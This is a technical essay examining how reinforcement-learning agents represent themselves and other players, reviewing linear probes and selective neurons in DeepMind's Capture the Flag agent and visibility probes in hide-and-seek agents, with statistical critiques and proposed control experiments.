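Usefulness might explain the order better. A team can't capture a flag until one of its players can find both bases, but a player can capture flags while ignoring its teammate. Experience might also explain the order, because beginners seldom pick up a flag, so early in training an agent would rarely have seen a teammate carrying one. Or the order might reflect what is easiest to see. On indoor maps, the walls of each base are in its team's colour, which fills much of the agent's view when it is there, whereas a teammate is often out of sight. The probing results are compatible with any of these explanations.

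Agents often followed their teammates midway through training, but later mostly stopped. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) link this change to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's online account of the *Science* paper. An agent that stops following its teammate hasn't necessarily lost track of it, so the decline is weak evidence about what the hidden state contained.

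### What the screen gives away

Each player's screen shows its own team, shield and flag status. The agent can therefore tell whether it has the flag without memory or inference, but to tell whether its teammate has it, the agent usually has to see the teammate carrying the flag or remember seeing this.

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, give an idea of how much a network can pick up from a display before any training. They fitted linear probes to an untrained image network on 22 Atari games and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a probe finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. For displayed items such as scores, clocks and remaining lives, the average was 0.58, compared with 0.13 for always guessing the commonest value. It was 0.31 for the position of the player's own character and 0.50 for the positions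 of other characters and large objects. So displays were easy to read, but facts about the player were not easier in general. (The averages cover different mixes of games, so small differences between them mean little.)

In Boxing, one of these games, both boxers are in full view. Anand and colleagues trained a network on the game without any reward and probed it for each boxer's position. For horizontal position, F1 was 0.56 for the player and 0.51 for the opponent. For vertical position, it was 0.37 and 0.38. These results suggest that a network may encode the player and the opponent about equally well when it can see both equally well, but this network never learned to play, so it is only a partial guide to agents that do. Two other training methods produced networks that encoded the on-screen clock with an F1 of about 0.8 but scored below 0.2 on the positions of both boxers.

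The Quake display may also show information about other players. The paper's phrase "flag status" could refer to whether the player is carrying a flag or to the state of each team's flag. Jaderberg and colleagues calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the agent's value estimate, its policy and the activity of a few neurons. The value estimate was sensitive to flags, other players and parts of the on-screen information. In one example, a neuron that signalled whether an opponent held a flag was at first sensitive to the opponent carrying it. After a tag and the flag's return, the neuron became sensitive to the on-screen information instead. This change would make sense if the display shows whether a team's flag is safe.

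If it does, the agent can obtain its teammate's status by subtraction. Let $f$ be 1 when somebody is carrying the opponents' flag, which only the agent or its teammate can do, and let $s$ be 1 when the agent is carrying it. The teammate's status is then

$$m = f - s.$$

A linear probe can do this subtraction itself, so it could report the teammate's status accurately even if the network had only copied two icons and computed nothing about the teammate. Larger teams would provide a better test, because with three players a side the subtraction shows only that one of the two teammates has the flag, not which one. The DeepMind team played matches with up to four players a side to see how well the agents coped, and researchers could use matches like these to test whether a probe can identify which teammate is the carrier.

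Rewards are a second source of information. The fast LSTM receives the previous step's reward as an input, and an FTW agent's rewards can depend on what its teammate and opponents do. According to the paper, the agent has no direct access to these events. But when it receives a reward for "teammate picked up the flag", it can tell that something good has just happened, and may be able to tell what from the size of the reward.

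The rewarded events include the agent being tagged while carrying the flag, but not its teammate being tagged while carrying it. Rewards could therefore mark both the start and the end of the agent's own run with the flag, but only the start of its teammate's run if that run ends with a tag. The self-play agent got no reward even at the start of its teammate's run, because Quake's default points give nothing for a teammate's pick-up.

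### Controls that could settle the question

The simplest control is to fit the same probes to the image instead of the hidden state. An 84-by-84 colour image contains 21,168 numbers. From these, a linear probe can easily detect an icon that always appears in the same place, but it will have difficulty finding a teammate who might appear anywhere and at any size. If the image probe does as well on "Do I have the flag?" as the hidden-state probe, the hidden-state probe's score is no evidence that the agent learned to represent its own status. The image probe should also receive some recent frames, since the hidden state can contain information from them.

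Bush and colleagues ran this control on their Sokoban agent. Their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter a given square, or "never" if it would not, using data for that square and its neighbours. For each of the four directions, F1 was about 0.87 from the last layer of the agent's memory and between 0.33 and 0.35 from the observation. For "never", by far the most common answer, F1 was 0.93 from the observation alone. A researcher who tries this on the Capture the Flag agent would likewise need to score the rare cases separately, or the image might look almost as informative as the hidden state.

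An image probe can show that the display contains enough information, but not that the agent relies on it. To test this, a researcher could cover the flag icon just after the agent picks up the flag and keep probing the hidden state. The probe's output should drop within a few steps if the hidden state only copies the display, but stay high until the agent loses the flag if the agent remembers having it. However, the agent has never seen a covered display and might malfunction. Training a new agent without the display would avoid this problem, but the researcher would also have to remove the reward input, which could otherwise reveal the pick-up.

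Adding an icon for the teammate's status and training an agent with both icons would be just as informative. If the two facts then became decodable at the same point in training, visibility would be a good explanation for why facts about the teammate came late.

Memory of the teammate needs a different test. The researcher could sort the frames by how long the teammate has been out of view and see how quickly the probe's score falls. For comparison, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that probes for how fast a partner performs its tasks, which an agent has to learn over time, became more accurate as an episode went on and the agent saw more of that partner.

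*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* came closer to testing agents with a display hidden. In its small grid experiment, each of two agents received its own goal as an input but never its partner's. A probe for the partner's goal started at chance, with an F1 of 0.34, and reached 0.90 by the fifth step. The starting score rules out a leak from the input. But by the fifth step the partner may already have been visibly heading for its goal, and the experiment did not probe the grid itself to measure how much this movement revealed.

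Nobody appears to have run either the image probe or the hidden-display test on the Capture the Flag agent. Researchers have since probed other networks for facts about both the agent itself and others. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, covers a driving network's own plans and its predictions about surrounding vehicles.

Researchers could have run a version of the hidden-display test on DeepMind's later agents without changing the screen. Jaderberg and colleagues trained these agents with every image arriving 267 milliseconds late (four steps at fifteen images a second). When an agent picks up the flag, its screen still shows it without the flag for four steps, so a probe could check whether the agent's hidden state has already changed during that time. The published account reports how these agents performed against human players, but doesn't report any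 probes of them.

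## Single neurons that follow one player's status

A linear probe can combine hundreds of neurons, so a good score doesn't show how many of them encode the fact. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore also looked for *selective neurons*, single units whose activity alone indicates whether a given fact holds. They found four in the FTW agent, including one that is active when the agent's teammate holds the flag.

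### How the search worked

Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 matches of the agent against Bot 3, the middle of five skill levels for Quake's scripted players. Each match had 4,500 steps, so they collected 450,000 hidden states, each paired with the true state of the game.

For each fact, they fitted a decision tree with a single split. Such a tree compares one neuron's activity with a cut-off and outputs one answer above it and another below. The fitting algorithm looks for the neuron and cut-off that best sort the steps into a "yes" group and a "no" group, as measured by Gini impurity. If a share $p$ of the steps in a group are positive, the group's impurity is

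$$G = 2p(1-p),$$

the chance that two steps picked at random from the group have different answers. It is zero if all the answers agree. The algorithm keeps the split with the lowest impurity, averaged over the two groups in proportion to their size. If the tree was right on more than 97% of steps, the DeepMind team called its neuron "distinctly selective".

A neuron could pass this test and still be wrong for 15 of the 500 minutes of play. The paper describes the teammate neuron as active "if and only if" the teammate is holding the flag, a stronger claim than the threshold supports.

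### Which facts the four neurons follow

Jaderberg and colleagues name two of the facts in the paper's text: the teammate holds the opponents' flag, and an opponent holds the flag of the agent's own team. In the diagram accompanying DeepMind's online account, they label one neuron "agent flag taken", which matches the second fact, and another "agent is respawning".

The text of the two accounts doesn't name the fourth fact. The obvious candidate is that the agent itself holds the opponents' flag. Neither text describes a neuron for this, although there is good evidence of one that tracks whether the teammate holds the flag.

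The respawning neuron does follow the agent's own status. But a respawning agent can't move, so the agent may easily detect this status from a few frames in which its actions have no effect. The "flag taken" neuron is active whichever of the two opponents has the flag, so it represents something about the opposing team or the flag rather than about one player.

These three neurons track facts about the agent, its teammate and its opponents, but no two track the same fact about different players. Directly comparing how the agent represents itself and others would need such a pair, for example one neuron for "I am respawning" and another for "my teammate is respawning".

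### What a 97% threshold lets through

The threshold applies to plain accuracy, which can be high just because a fact is rarely true. If the teammate holds the flag on 2% of steps, a tree that always outputs "no" is 98% accurate and passes, even if the network is untrained.

A neuron might be active on 80% of the steps when the teammate holds the flag and on 1% of the others. If the teammate holds the flag on 200 of 10,000 steps, the neuron would be active on 160 of those and on 98 others. Its accuracy would be 98.6%, barely better than the 98% from always answering "no", while its balanced accuracy would be 89.5%. The teammate would have the flag on only 62% of the steps when the neuron is active. The neuron is still clearly informative, and splitting on it cuts the Gini impurity roughly in half, from 0.039 to 0.020. The search can therefore pick out a good neuron for a rare fact, but the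 97% threshold can't distinguish it from a useless one.

How much the threshold guarantees depends on how common the fact is. If the fact holds on a share $p$ of steps, with $p$ between 3% and 50%, the worst case is that all the errors are missed positives. Balanced accuracy is then

$$1 - \frac{0.015}{p}.$$

| Share of steps on which the fact holds | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Lowest balanced accuracy at 97% accuracy |
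|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 92.5% |

The teammate probably holds the flag on far more than 2% of steps. In a version of the game without opponents, pairs of FTW agents scored an average of 37 flags in five minutes, or one every eight seconds. If carrying takes up half of that time and the two agents share it equally, each holds the flag for about a quarter of the match. Bot 3 would slow them down, but probably not enough to cut that share to 2%. So the teammate neuron is probably a real finding.

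The neuron for an opponent holding the flag is more doubtful. FTW agents won nearly all their matches against teams of Bot 3 on indoor maps, and opponents who lose that often may seldom hold a flag for long. Respawning may also be rare if the bots seldom tag the agent. Reporting each neuron's hits and false alarms separately would show whether it tracks the status it is said to follow.

The choice of measure matters in other networks too. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues compared four measures of selectivity on AlexNet, an image classifier. They found no unit that was 100% selective for one category and concluded that such measures can make units look more selective than they are.

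### From many neurons to one

After 45,000 training games, the agent used many neurons to encode whether its teammate had the flag. By around 200,000 games, a single neuron was enough to encode this. Jaderberg and colleagues call this change compression.

DeepMind's chart of playing strength shows the FTW agents passing average human players at around 100,000 games and strong ones at around 180,000, so the neuron appeared at about the time the agents overtook strong human players. This timing doesn't show that the neuron improved their play, because much else about the agents changed over the same period, and they could already play, at a lower level, when the same information was spread across neurons.

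It is also unclear whether the information moved into one neuron or that neuron gained an extra, clearer copy of it. A researcher could test this by deleting the neuron from the recorded hidden states and fitting a new probe to the rest. If the new probe still predicted the player's status well, the earlier, distributed code would still be present in the other neurons.

It is also unclear how reliably such neurons form. During training, an agent that kept losing to another member of the population copied that member's network. A neuron that formed in one agent could therefore spread to others, so finding it in several of the 30 agents would not show that it formed independently in each. Training new populations from different random weights would be a better check.

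### What on the screen drives a neuron

The DeepMind team's maps of which pixels affect a neuron, mentioned earlier, come from *saliency analysis*. If $n_t$ is the neuron's activity at step $t$ and $x_{t,ij}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the neuron's sensitivity to that pixel is

$$S_{t,ij} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial n_t}{\partial x_{t,ij}} \right\rVert_1,$$

which adds up how strongly the neuron would respond to a tiny change in each of the pixel's three colour values.

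The neuron that follows "an opponent holds a flag" shifts its sensitivity from the flag carrier to the on-screen information in only four steps. Halfway through, it is sensitive to both opponents.

This suggests that the neuron doesn't just detect one image, such as a player with a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues compare the teammate neuron to *concept cells*, neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or object in many forms, such as different photographs and a written name. The opponent neuron fits that comparison better than a detector of flag-carrying figures would, because it draws on both the scene and the display.

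But this is one example that the researchers selected. The method also measures only the neuron's sensitivity to the current image, so a neuron that accurately kept a fact entirely in memory would have a nearly blank map. The maps don't show how the neuron affects the agent's actions, and the paper reports no experiment in which the researchers changed a neuron's activity to see how the agent's behaviour would respond.

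### Whether a selective neuron means a separate code

A neuron that is active only when the teammate holds the flag is inactive when the agent holds it, so the network represents the two situations differently in at least one unit. The rest of the hidden state may still represent them similarly.

Network B has two units, with activations of (2, 1) when the agent has possession, (2, 0) when its teammate does and (0, 0) when nobody does. The second unit responds only to the agent's own possession, but the code is largely shared because the first unit responds equally to both players. No single unit picks out the teammate. If the second unit responded only to the teammate's possession instead, a search for selective neurons would find one for the teammate and none for the agent, which is the pattern that written accounts of Capture the Flag describe.

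A network can have a selective neuron for each player and still represent the players with a largely shared code. In a network with three units, for example, the state might be (3, 1, 0) when the agent holds the flag, (3, 0, 1) when its teammate does and (0, 0, 0) when nobody does. The second unit tracks the agent perfectly, and the third tracks the teammate perfectly. But the first unit responds to both players, and three times as strongly, so the two states are only 26 degrees apart. A probe trained to distinguish "I hold it" from "nobody holds it" would also output "I hold it" whenever the teammate had the flag.

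The DeepMind team published some evidence about the whole hidden state, in the form of *neural response maps*. For each fact $y$, a map shows how much each neuron's average activity differs between steps when the fact is true and steps when it is false:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid y = 0].$$

Comparing the map for "I have the flag" with the map for "my teammate has the flag" would give an angle between the two codes, but the paper shows the maps only as pictures and gives no angles. The angles would also be too wide because, as in cross-decoding, each player's negative cases include steps when the other has the flag. If each player held the flag on 20% of steps, the response maps for network B would be 43 degrees apart, although its codes are 27 degrees apart. The maps for network A, which has a separate unit for each player, would be 118 degrees apart instead of 90.

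### What it means if no neuron is selective

The search can fail to find a neuron even though the network encodes the fact well, as in the FTW agent at 45,000 games. If a fact shifted the activity of each of 100 neurons by half the standard deviation of that neuron's noise, a probe reading one neuron would detect the fact with a balanced accuracy of only 60%, but a probe combining all 100 would reach 99% if the noise were independent. The same 100 neurons could also encode another fact, or the same fact about another player, with a different pattern of increases and decreases.

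Such mixing is probably common. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, assumes that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units. Each unit then mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as what the robot's gripper is doing, is spread over several units. The absence of a selective neuron is therefore weak evidence of anything, because the codes for two players could be entirely separate even if neither player had its own neuron.

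A single split can also miss a neuron that distinguishes the players. For example, a neuron's activity might be 0 when nobody holds the flag, 1 when the teammate does and 2 when the agent does. A cut-off at 1.5 detects the agent's possession perfectly, but no single cut-off isolates the teammate's. If each of them holds the flag on 20% of steps, the best single-split tree for the teammate is right 80% of the time, no better than always predicting that the teammate doesn't have the flag. The search would find a neuron for the agent's status but none for the teammate's, although the same neuron represents both.

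There is some evidence that networks use the size of an activation in this way. The forum post *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes experiments on an agent in a maze with four arms and a different target in each. The researchers added the same number to every activation in one layer, and the agent headed for different targets depending on the number. This suggests that the layer represented targets partly by how active its neurons were, not just by which ones were active. The targets were objects rather than other players, but an agent could represent players similarly.

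### A "social neuron" in a later agent

DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022, published in a journal in 2023) describes single neurons in another agent. The agent moves through a simulated landscape containing coloured spheres and earns a reward for visiting them in the right order. It isn't told the order, but it can follow an expert player who knows it. The expert later disappears, and the agent has to continue from memory.

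The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict from the agent's hidden state whether the expert was present, then examined the neurons it weighted most heavily. The activity of these *social neurons* differed sharply, and often in sign, depending on whether the expert was present. Ten probes with different random starting points gave the most weight to largely the same neurons.

The team also intervened on these neurons and compared the results with a control. The published chart shows the effect on the probe's accuracy in predicting the expert's presence. This is evidence that the probe depends on the social neurons, but not that the agent's movements do. The agents with the clearest social neurons had also been trained on a side task that pushed them to represent the expert by rewarding the network for predicting the expert's relative position. The FTW agent had no such side task.

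The same agent has a *goal neuron*, which is active while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the visit earns a reward. So this network has one neuron that tracks a fact about the agent and others that track a fact about another player, but, as in Capture the Flag, the two facts are different. A researcher could test for the same fact in both players by checking whether the goal neuron also responds when the expert is inside a sphere. Because the agent usually follows close behind the expert, both are often inside at nearly the same time, so the test would need moments when the expert has entered and the agent hasn't.

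### Looking for features instead of neurons

Since 2025, researchers studying what a policy represents have increasingly turned from single neurons to *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. It is trained to reconstruct the hidden state accurately while keeping most features at zero. A single feature may capture a fact that is spread over 100 neurons.

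*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applied the method to a robot policy over 500 task attempts. The autoencoder had 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at once, and the researchers looked for features associated with success or failure. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined agents that sort shapes into buckets according to hidden rules. It scores each feature by precision, which is how often a given fact holds when the feature is active, and also measures what share of the cases where the fact holds are covered by the precise features. This avoids the weakness of the 97% threshold, since the neuron with 98.6% accuracy in the example above would have a precision of only 62%.

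Neither study involves teammates or opponents. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that train together, but its features come from a separate language model that reads transcripts of their play. These features describe how the agents' behaviour changes over training, but do not directly describe the agents' hidden states. There seems to be no published sparse-autoencoder study of the hidden state of an agent like FTW.

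Such a study could show whether one feature is active for any flag carrier or whether each player has a separate feature. But an autoencoder can also split a shared code into separate features, because it is trained to keep few features active. In network B, it could use one feature for "somebody on my team has the flag" and another for "it is me". Both are active when the agent has the flag, with a total activity of 3. It could instead use one feature pointing at (2, 1), for the agent, and another pointing at (2, 0), for its teammate. Only one is then active at a time, with an activity of about 2.2 for the agent and 2 for the teammate. A common form of training penalises total activity, so it would favour the second solution, which gives each player a feature even though the two directions are only 27 degrees apart. Researchers would therefore have to measure the angle between the features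 as well as count them.

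## Whether a hiding agent knows that it can be seen

A hider's screen doesn't show whether a seeker can see the hider, unlike a player's screen in Capture the Flag, which shows whether that player has the flag. Whether the seeker can see the hider depends on where the seeker is, which way it is facing and what stands between them, so the hider has to work out a fact about itself from another player's viewpoint. Chen and colleagues used linear probes to test whether their hiders did this. They write in the version of the paper published in 2020 that the agents exhibit "knowledge of its own visibility to other agents".

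One probe in their study predicts whether the seeker can see the hider, and the other predicts whether the hider can see the seeker. Together they test whether the agent represents the same fact, being visible to the opponent, about both itself and the other player. The Capture the Flag neurons lacked such a matched pair.

### Seven hiders and two probes

The game takes place in a square arena, 14 units on each side, with obstacles to hide behind. Both players have a 120-degree field of view and start facing each other. The hider can move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stand still. It earns 0.001 for each step it survives and loses 1 when the seeker catches it. A game lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the penalty for being caught is as large as the total reward for surviving a full game.

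The basic hider moves at 2 units a second and the seeker at 1.5. Chen and colleagues trained six more hiders from scratch, each under different conditions:

- A slow hider moves at 1 unit a second.
- A fast hider can accelerate beyond the basic speed.
- A hider rewarded for staying unseen gets an extra 0.001 at each step when the seeker can't see it and loses 0.001 when the seeker can.
- A fast hider gets the same extra reward.
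- One hider faces a seeker that wanders between random places until it sees the hider.
- Another faces that seeker on maps where the number and positions of the obstacles also vary.

After 8 million training steps, the researchers fitted the two probes to the activity in the middle of each network. They did the same for a network with random weights in each condition. The table lists the hiders by how long they survived.

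| Hider | Average steps survived | "The seeker sees me", trained | Same probe, untrained | Gain in points | "I see the seeker", trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 73 | 81.08% | 68.92% | 12.2 | 83.50% |
| Rewarded for staying unseen | 236 | 94.92% | 66.17% | 28.8 | 95.75% |
| Random seeker | 277 | 94.58% | 64.92% | 29.7 | 96.42% |
| Random seeker and maps | 291 | 95.00% | 71.17% | 23.8 | 95.92% |
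| Fast, rewarded for staying unseen | 406 | 63.17% | 60.00% | 3.2 | 78.08% |
| Basic | 500 | 75.17% | 64.42% | 10.8 | 90.83% |
| Fast | 526 | 77.92% | 60.17% | 17.8 | 89.67% |

Every trained network did better than its untrained counterpart, but the size of the lead varied widely. Nearly all the published accuracies are whole multiples of 1/1,200, which suggests that each probe was tested on 1,200 images. With that many images, chance could easily explain the 3-point lead of the fast, rewarded hider, but not the leads of 24 to 30 points.

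These scores are plain accuracies, and the paper doesn't report how often the correct answer was "yes". A fitted probe seldom does much worse than always giving the more common answer, so the untrained scores roughly limit how common either answer could be. For the basic hider, for example, neither answer can have been correct for much more than 64% of the test images. An uneven split between "yes" and "no" therefore can't explain the scores near 95%.

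### When seeing and being seen coincide

A good score on "the seeker sees me" might come from a network that only detects the seeker. Lines of sight run both ways, so the two facts have a common part. Let $L$ mean that no obstacle stands between the players. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the direction the hider is facing and the direction of the seeker, and let $\theta$ be the corresponding angle for the seeker. With 120-degree fields of view,

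$$S = L \ \text{and}\ |\varphi| \le 60^\circ, \qquad H = L \ \text{and}\ |\theta| \le 60^\circ,$$

where $S$ is "I see the seeker" and $H$ is "the seeker sees me". The facts differ only when one player is facing the other and the other is looking elsewhere. A seeker that has spotted the hider heads straight for it, which keeps $\theta$ close to zero. During a chase, then, the two facts agree for as long as the hider keeps the seeker in view.

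If the two facts agree in a share $a$ of frames, and a detector of the seeker is right in a share $q$ of frames, using that detector to predict $H$ gives an accuracy of

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q),$$

provided its errors are equally common whether or not the facts agree. It is right when the facts agree and it detects the seeker correctly, or when they disagree and it makes a mistake. With 85% agreement and a 90% accurate detector, the result is 0.765 + 0.015, or 78%. This is higher than the basic hider's score of 75%, although the detector contains nothing about the seeker's viewpoint.

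A cross-decoding test on ordinary frames would give the same 78%. A probe trained on "I see the seeker" and tested on "the seeker sees me" would appear to transfer even if the network encoded the two facts separately, because they tend to be true together.

Running the formula backwards shows how much agreement would be enough to explain each hider's score without any code for self-visibility:

| Hider | Agreement that would explain the score |
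|---|---|
| Fast, rewarded for staying unseen | 73% |
| Basic | 81% |
| Fast | 85% |
| Slow | 96% |
| Random seeker | 98% |
| Random seeker and maps | 99% |
| Rewarded for staying unseen | 99% |

The explanation requires nothing unusual for the first three hiders, but for the last three it works only if, in almost every frame, either both players see each other or neither sees the other. This condition is demanding, but a hider that backs away while watching the seeker could come close to meeting it.

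Chen and colleagues collected the data needed to settle this. They ran each policy for 50,000 steps and counted how often it entered every combination of $S$, $H$ and whether an obstacle was in view. But in their chart they subtracted the frequencies for an untrained policy, so it shows only which situations training made more or less common. Readers can't recover the actual rate of agreement from it.

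The chart still gives some idea of where the facts come apart:

| Situation | What the hider's image contains | Would a seeker detector predict $H$ correctly? | Hiders that training drew towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other | The seeker, facing the hider | Yes | None singled out in the paper |
| Neither sees the other | No seeker | Yes | Slow; fast and rewarded |
| Only the hider sees | The seeker, facing away | No | Fast and rewarded |
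| Only the seeker sees | No seeker | No | Basic |

The basic hider learned to turn its back and run, so it was often visible to a seeker it couldn't see. The fast hider rewarded for staying unseen often watched the seeker from behind. These two hiders spent extra time in situations where only one player could see the other, and they have the two lowest scores for self-visibility. The slow hider often had an obstacle in front of it and no seeker in view, so neither player could see the other, and its two probe scores are within 3 points of each other. We would expect this pattern if the probes relied heavily on detecting the seeker.

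A low score is also hard to interpret, because these networks have no memory and the image doesn't show the seeker when it is behind the hider. Suppose that the seeker is out of the picture in 40% of frames and sees the hider in half of those. A network that judged every other frame correctly and guessed on these would be right about 80% of the time, or more if it could infer something from walls and obstacles. The basic hider's 75% might therefore be close to the best that any network without memory could do.

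Frames in which the hider sees the seeker can separate "I see the seeker" from "the seeker sees me". A seeker detector always outputs "yes" on these frames, so its balanced accuracy on "the seeker sees me" is 50%. A probe that does better must be using something else, such as the seeker's heading or distance. If the seeker looks different from the front and the back, a researcher could also render the same scene twice, with the seeker turned towards the hider in one image and away from it in the other. If the hider fled in only one case, its behaviour would depend on the seeker's viewpoint.

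Of the seven policies, the fast, rewarded hider was the most likely to go from neither player seeing the other to seeing the seeker without being seen. Yet its probe for self-visibility performs the worst of the seven, barely better than the untrained network's. One possible reason is that the probes read a middle layer, and the network could work out the seeker's heading in later layers. Another is that the hider is fast enough to circle behind the seeker using a simple routine that doesn't require telling, at each moment, whether it is exposed.

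Chen and colleagues cite a study titled "Why do young children hide by closing their eyes?" A hider that treated "I can't see the seeker" as "the seeker can't see me" would be making much the same mistake, and it could still score well on ordinary probing.

### Whether a handicap improves the representation

Chen and colleagues explain their results mainly by arguing that a moderate disadvantage produces the best representations. In their account, a hider that is too strong can simply react to the seeker and run, and one that is too weak never learns anything useful. A hider in the "sweet spot" between them has to learn about its surroundings to make up for its weakness. They support this with a chart of self-visibility accuracy against survival time, with a parabola drawn through the seven points.

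The three hiders with scores near 95% do lie in the middle, between 236 and 291 steps. But a parabola has three adjustable numbers, and there are only seven points. A least-squares fit to the published figures accounts for about 39% of the variation in accuracy. If survival had nothing to do with accuracy, random scatter would produce a fit at least this good about 37% of the time. Using each network's gain over its untrained counterpart instead lowers the figure to 30%. Each point also comes from a single trained policy, so nobody can tell how far it would have moved if that hider were retrained from different random weights.

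The left half of the curve depends only on the slow hider. According to the paper, features are "clearly poor" if an agent can't avoid capture at all, and the slow hider almost never avoided it. The published success rates match whole numbers of games out of 97, which would mean that it escaped once. Even that escape may not have involved hiding, since one of the paper's illustrations shows a slow hider surviving by staying in a spot where a design flaw protects it. Yet its self-visibility score of 81.08% is higher than those of the three hiders that survived longest. On the right half of the curve, accuracy rises with survival, from 63% to 75% to 78%, although the hypothesis predicts a fall.

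Survival time is also a questionable measure of disadvantage, because it depends on what the hider was rewarded for in training. The hider rewarded for staying unseen has the same speed, seeker and map as the basic hider, so it has no handicap, but it survives for less than half as long. It earns 0.002 for each step out of sight and a net of zero for each step in view, where a 0.001 penalty for being seen cancels the 0.001 reward for surviving. This gives it less reason to prolong a chase in the open, which helps explain its shorter survival.

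That extra reward also weakens the claim that this hider's knowledge of its visibility emerged by itself. Chen and colleagues stress that they used none of the probe's labels in training. But the extra reward is positive exactly when the label is "unseen" and negative exactly when it is "seen", so the learning algorithm received the same information as the label at every step. Encoding visibility would directly help the part of the network that estimates future reward, which shares its early layers with the part that chooses actions. The extra reward wasn't sufficient, though, since the fast hider with it scored 15 points lower than the fast hider without it.

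Only one of the seven hiders is slower than its seeker. The paper describes the basic hider as having the same speed as the seeker, but according to its figures the hider is a third faster. The scores for the slow, basic and fast hiders, which differ only in speed, were 81%, 75% and 78%, with no peak at the middle speed. By contrast, making the seeker random raised the score from 75% to 95%.

A random seeker could have this effect without any compensation for weakness. The scripted seeker follows a fixed patrol on a fixed map, so a hider can learn a routine that works without watching closely, but it has to watch for a seeker that might be anywhere. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that these hiders had to watch the seeker more often. A random seeker could also change how often the players face each other, which would raise the score by making the two facts agree more often. Testing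 the probes for all seven networks on the same set of images, with equal numbers from each of the four situations, would show which explanation is right.

### Experiments that pull two viewpoints apart

A better-designed task makes the reward depend on what the other player sees while holding the agent's own view constant. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based one on an experiment with chimpanzees, in which a low-ranking animal got more food when a dominant one couldn't see some of it. Their learning agent shares a small grid with a dominant agent that doesn't learn. The reward for eating the food is 1,000 if the dominant agent can't see the food and −1,000 if it can.

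The food is in the learning agent's field of view in all the experiments, so the agent can't tell from seeing the food whether eating it is safe. It has to combine the food's position with the dominant agent's position and orientation. The best version, which received its observations and chose its movements relative to its own position, ate the food in 93% of the episodes where it was safe and left it alone in 99% of the episodes where it wasn't.

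Labash and colleagues then fitted linear classifiers to every layer, from the raw input to the output, to predict whether the dominant agent could see the food. The classifiers were reliable for three of the four types of trained agent. Accuracy rose from layer to layer and peaked around the last convolutional layer and the LSTM, so the networks were doing more than passing on their input. This is stronger evidence than that from the self-visibility probes, because the agent's own view can't substitute for the other's.

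This evidence concerns a simpler problem, though. The network received the dominant agent's orientation as an explicit code rather than as pixels, and no obstacles blocked anyone's view. The fact concerned the visibility of a piece of food, not of the agent itself. Labash and colleagues call their agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking because the agents needed thousands of episodes of practice on the test task itself, whereas children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training.

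They also trained a network only to report whether the dominant agent could see the food at the start of an episode, with no movement involved. Its accuracy passed 90% within four rounds of training when the grid was drawn from a fixed overhead viewpoint, but reached only about 83% after twenty rounds when the grid was drawn from the agent's own position. Egocentric observation thus made it harder to compute what another agent could see, although the agents that had to walk to the food learned best with it.

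*The SocialAI School* (2023) provides a check that uses behaviour instead of hidden states. In one of its tasks, an agent has to infer from a peer's field of view whether to eat an apple. The paper compares the normal agent with one trained without seeing the peer. The normal agent did better, so it was using the peer's location and gaze direction. It still did worse than an agent trained with no peer present, for which eating the apple was always safe. Chen and colleagues could have run a similar control by making the seeker invisible in the hider's images. Any remaining ability to predict self-visibility would then have to come from the surroundings.

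Two years after the original game, the Columbia group built a hider that explicitly computes the seeker's viewpoint. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) used small wheeled robots and two networks. The first takes the hider's current view and a planned route and produces an image of what the seeker will see up to 25 seconds later. The second uses that image to predict whether the seeker will catch the hider. On 1,000 new simulated examples, the predictions were right 88.45% of the time, compared with 76.61% when the first network predicted the hider's own future view instead.

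The 12-point difference suggests that a hider that represents only its own view lacks information it could use, at least against a seeker with a fixed policy. But it doesn't show that a network would learn that information from reward alone. During training, the robot's network received the seeker's actual view as the correct answer, while the 2019 hiders never received such a signal.

More recent tests mostly question models that already handle images and language. *SpatialToM* (2026) gives a model the images seen by one agent and asks about another agent's view, knowledge or behaviour. In one of its 14 tasks, the model must use a sequence of images to identify the object that the other agent never saw as it moved and turned. Because the two agents' viewpoints differ, it is harder for the model to succeed by reporting its own view. A correct answer shows that the model can work out what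 another agent sees, but not whether it encodes its own visibility separately from the other agent's.

### What OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments measured

OpenAI's version of hide-and-seek is much better known. Baker and colleagues give evidence about what its agents do and how well they learn other tasks afterwards. They do not report, in the paper or its appendices, that neurons in the agents keep track of themselves and the other players, though it is easy to misremember the work as showing this.

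Hiders began building shelters after about 25 million games, seekers began using ramps after another 75 million, and by 380 million the seekers had learned to ride on top of a box. Hiders also seemed to cooperate. They often fetched separate boxes for the same shelter, and in the preparation phase teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

None of this requires a hider to represent whether it is visible at a given moment. The hiders build a closed shelter before the seekers can move, and it hides everyone inside. Teammates could likewise end up with different boxes because each goes to the nearest one. In a variant with food, the hiders could eat only while all of them were out of the seekers' sight. They built their shelter around the food, so they could eat without checking whether a seeker was looking.

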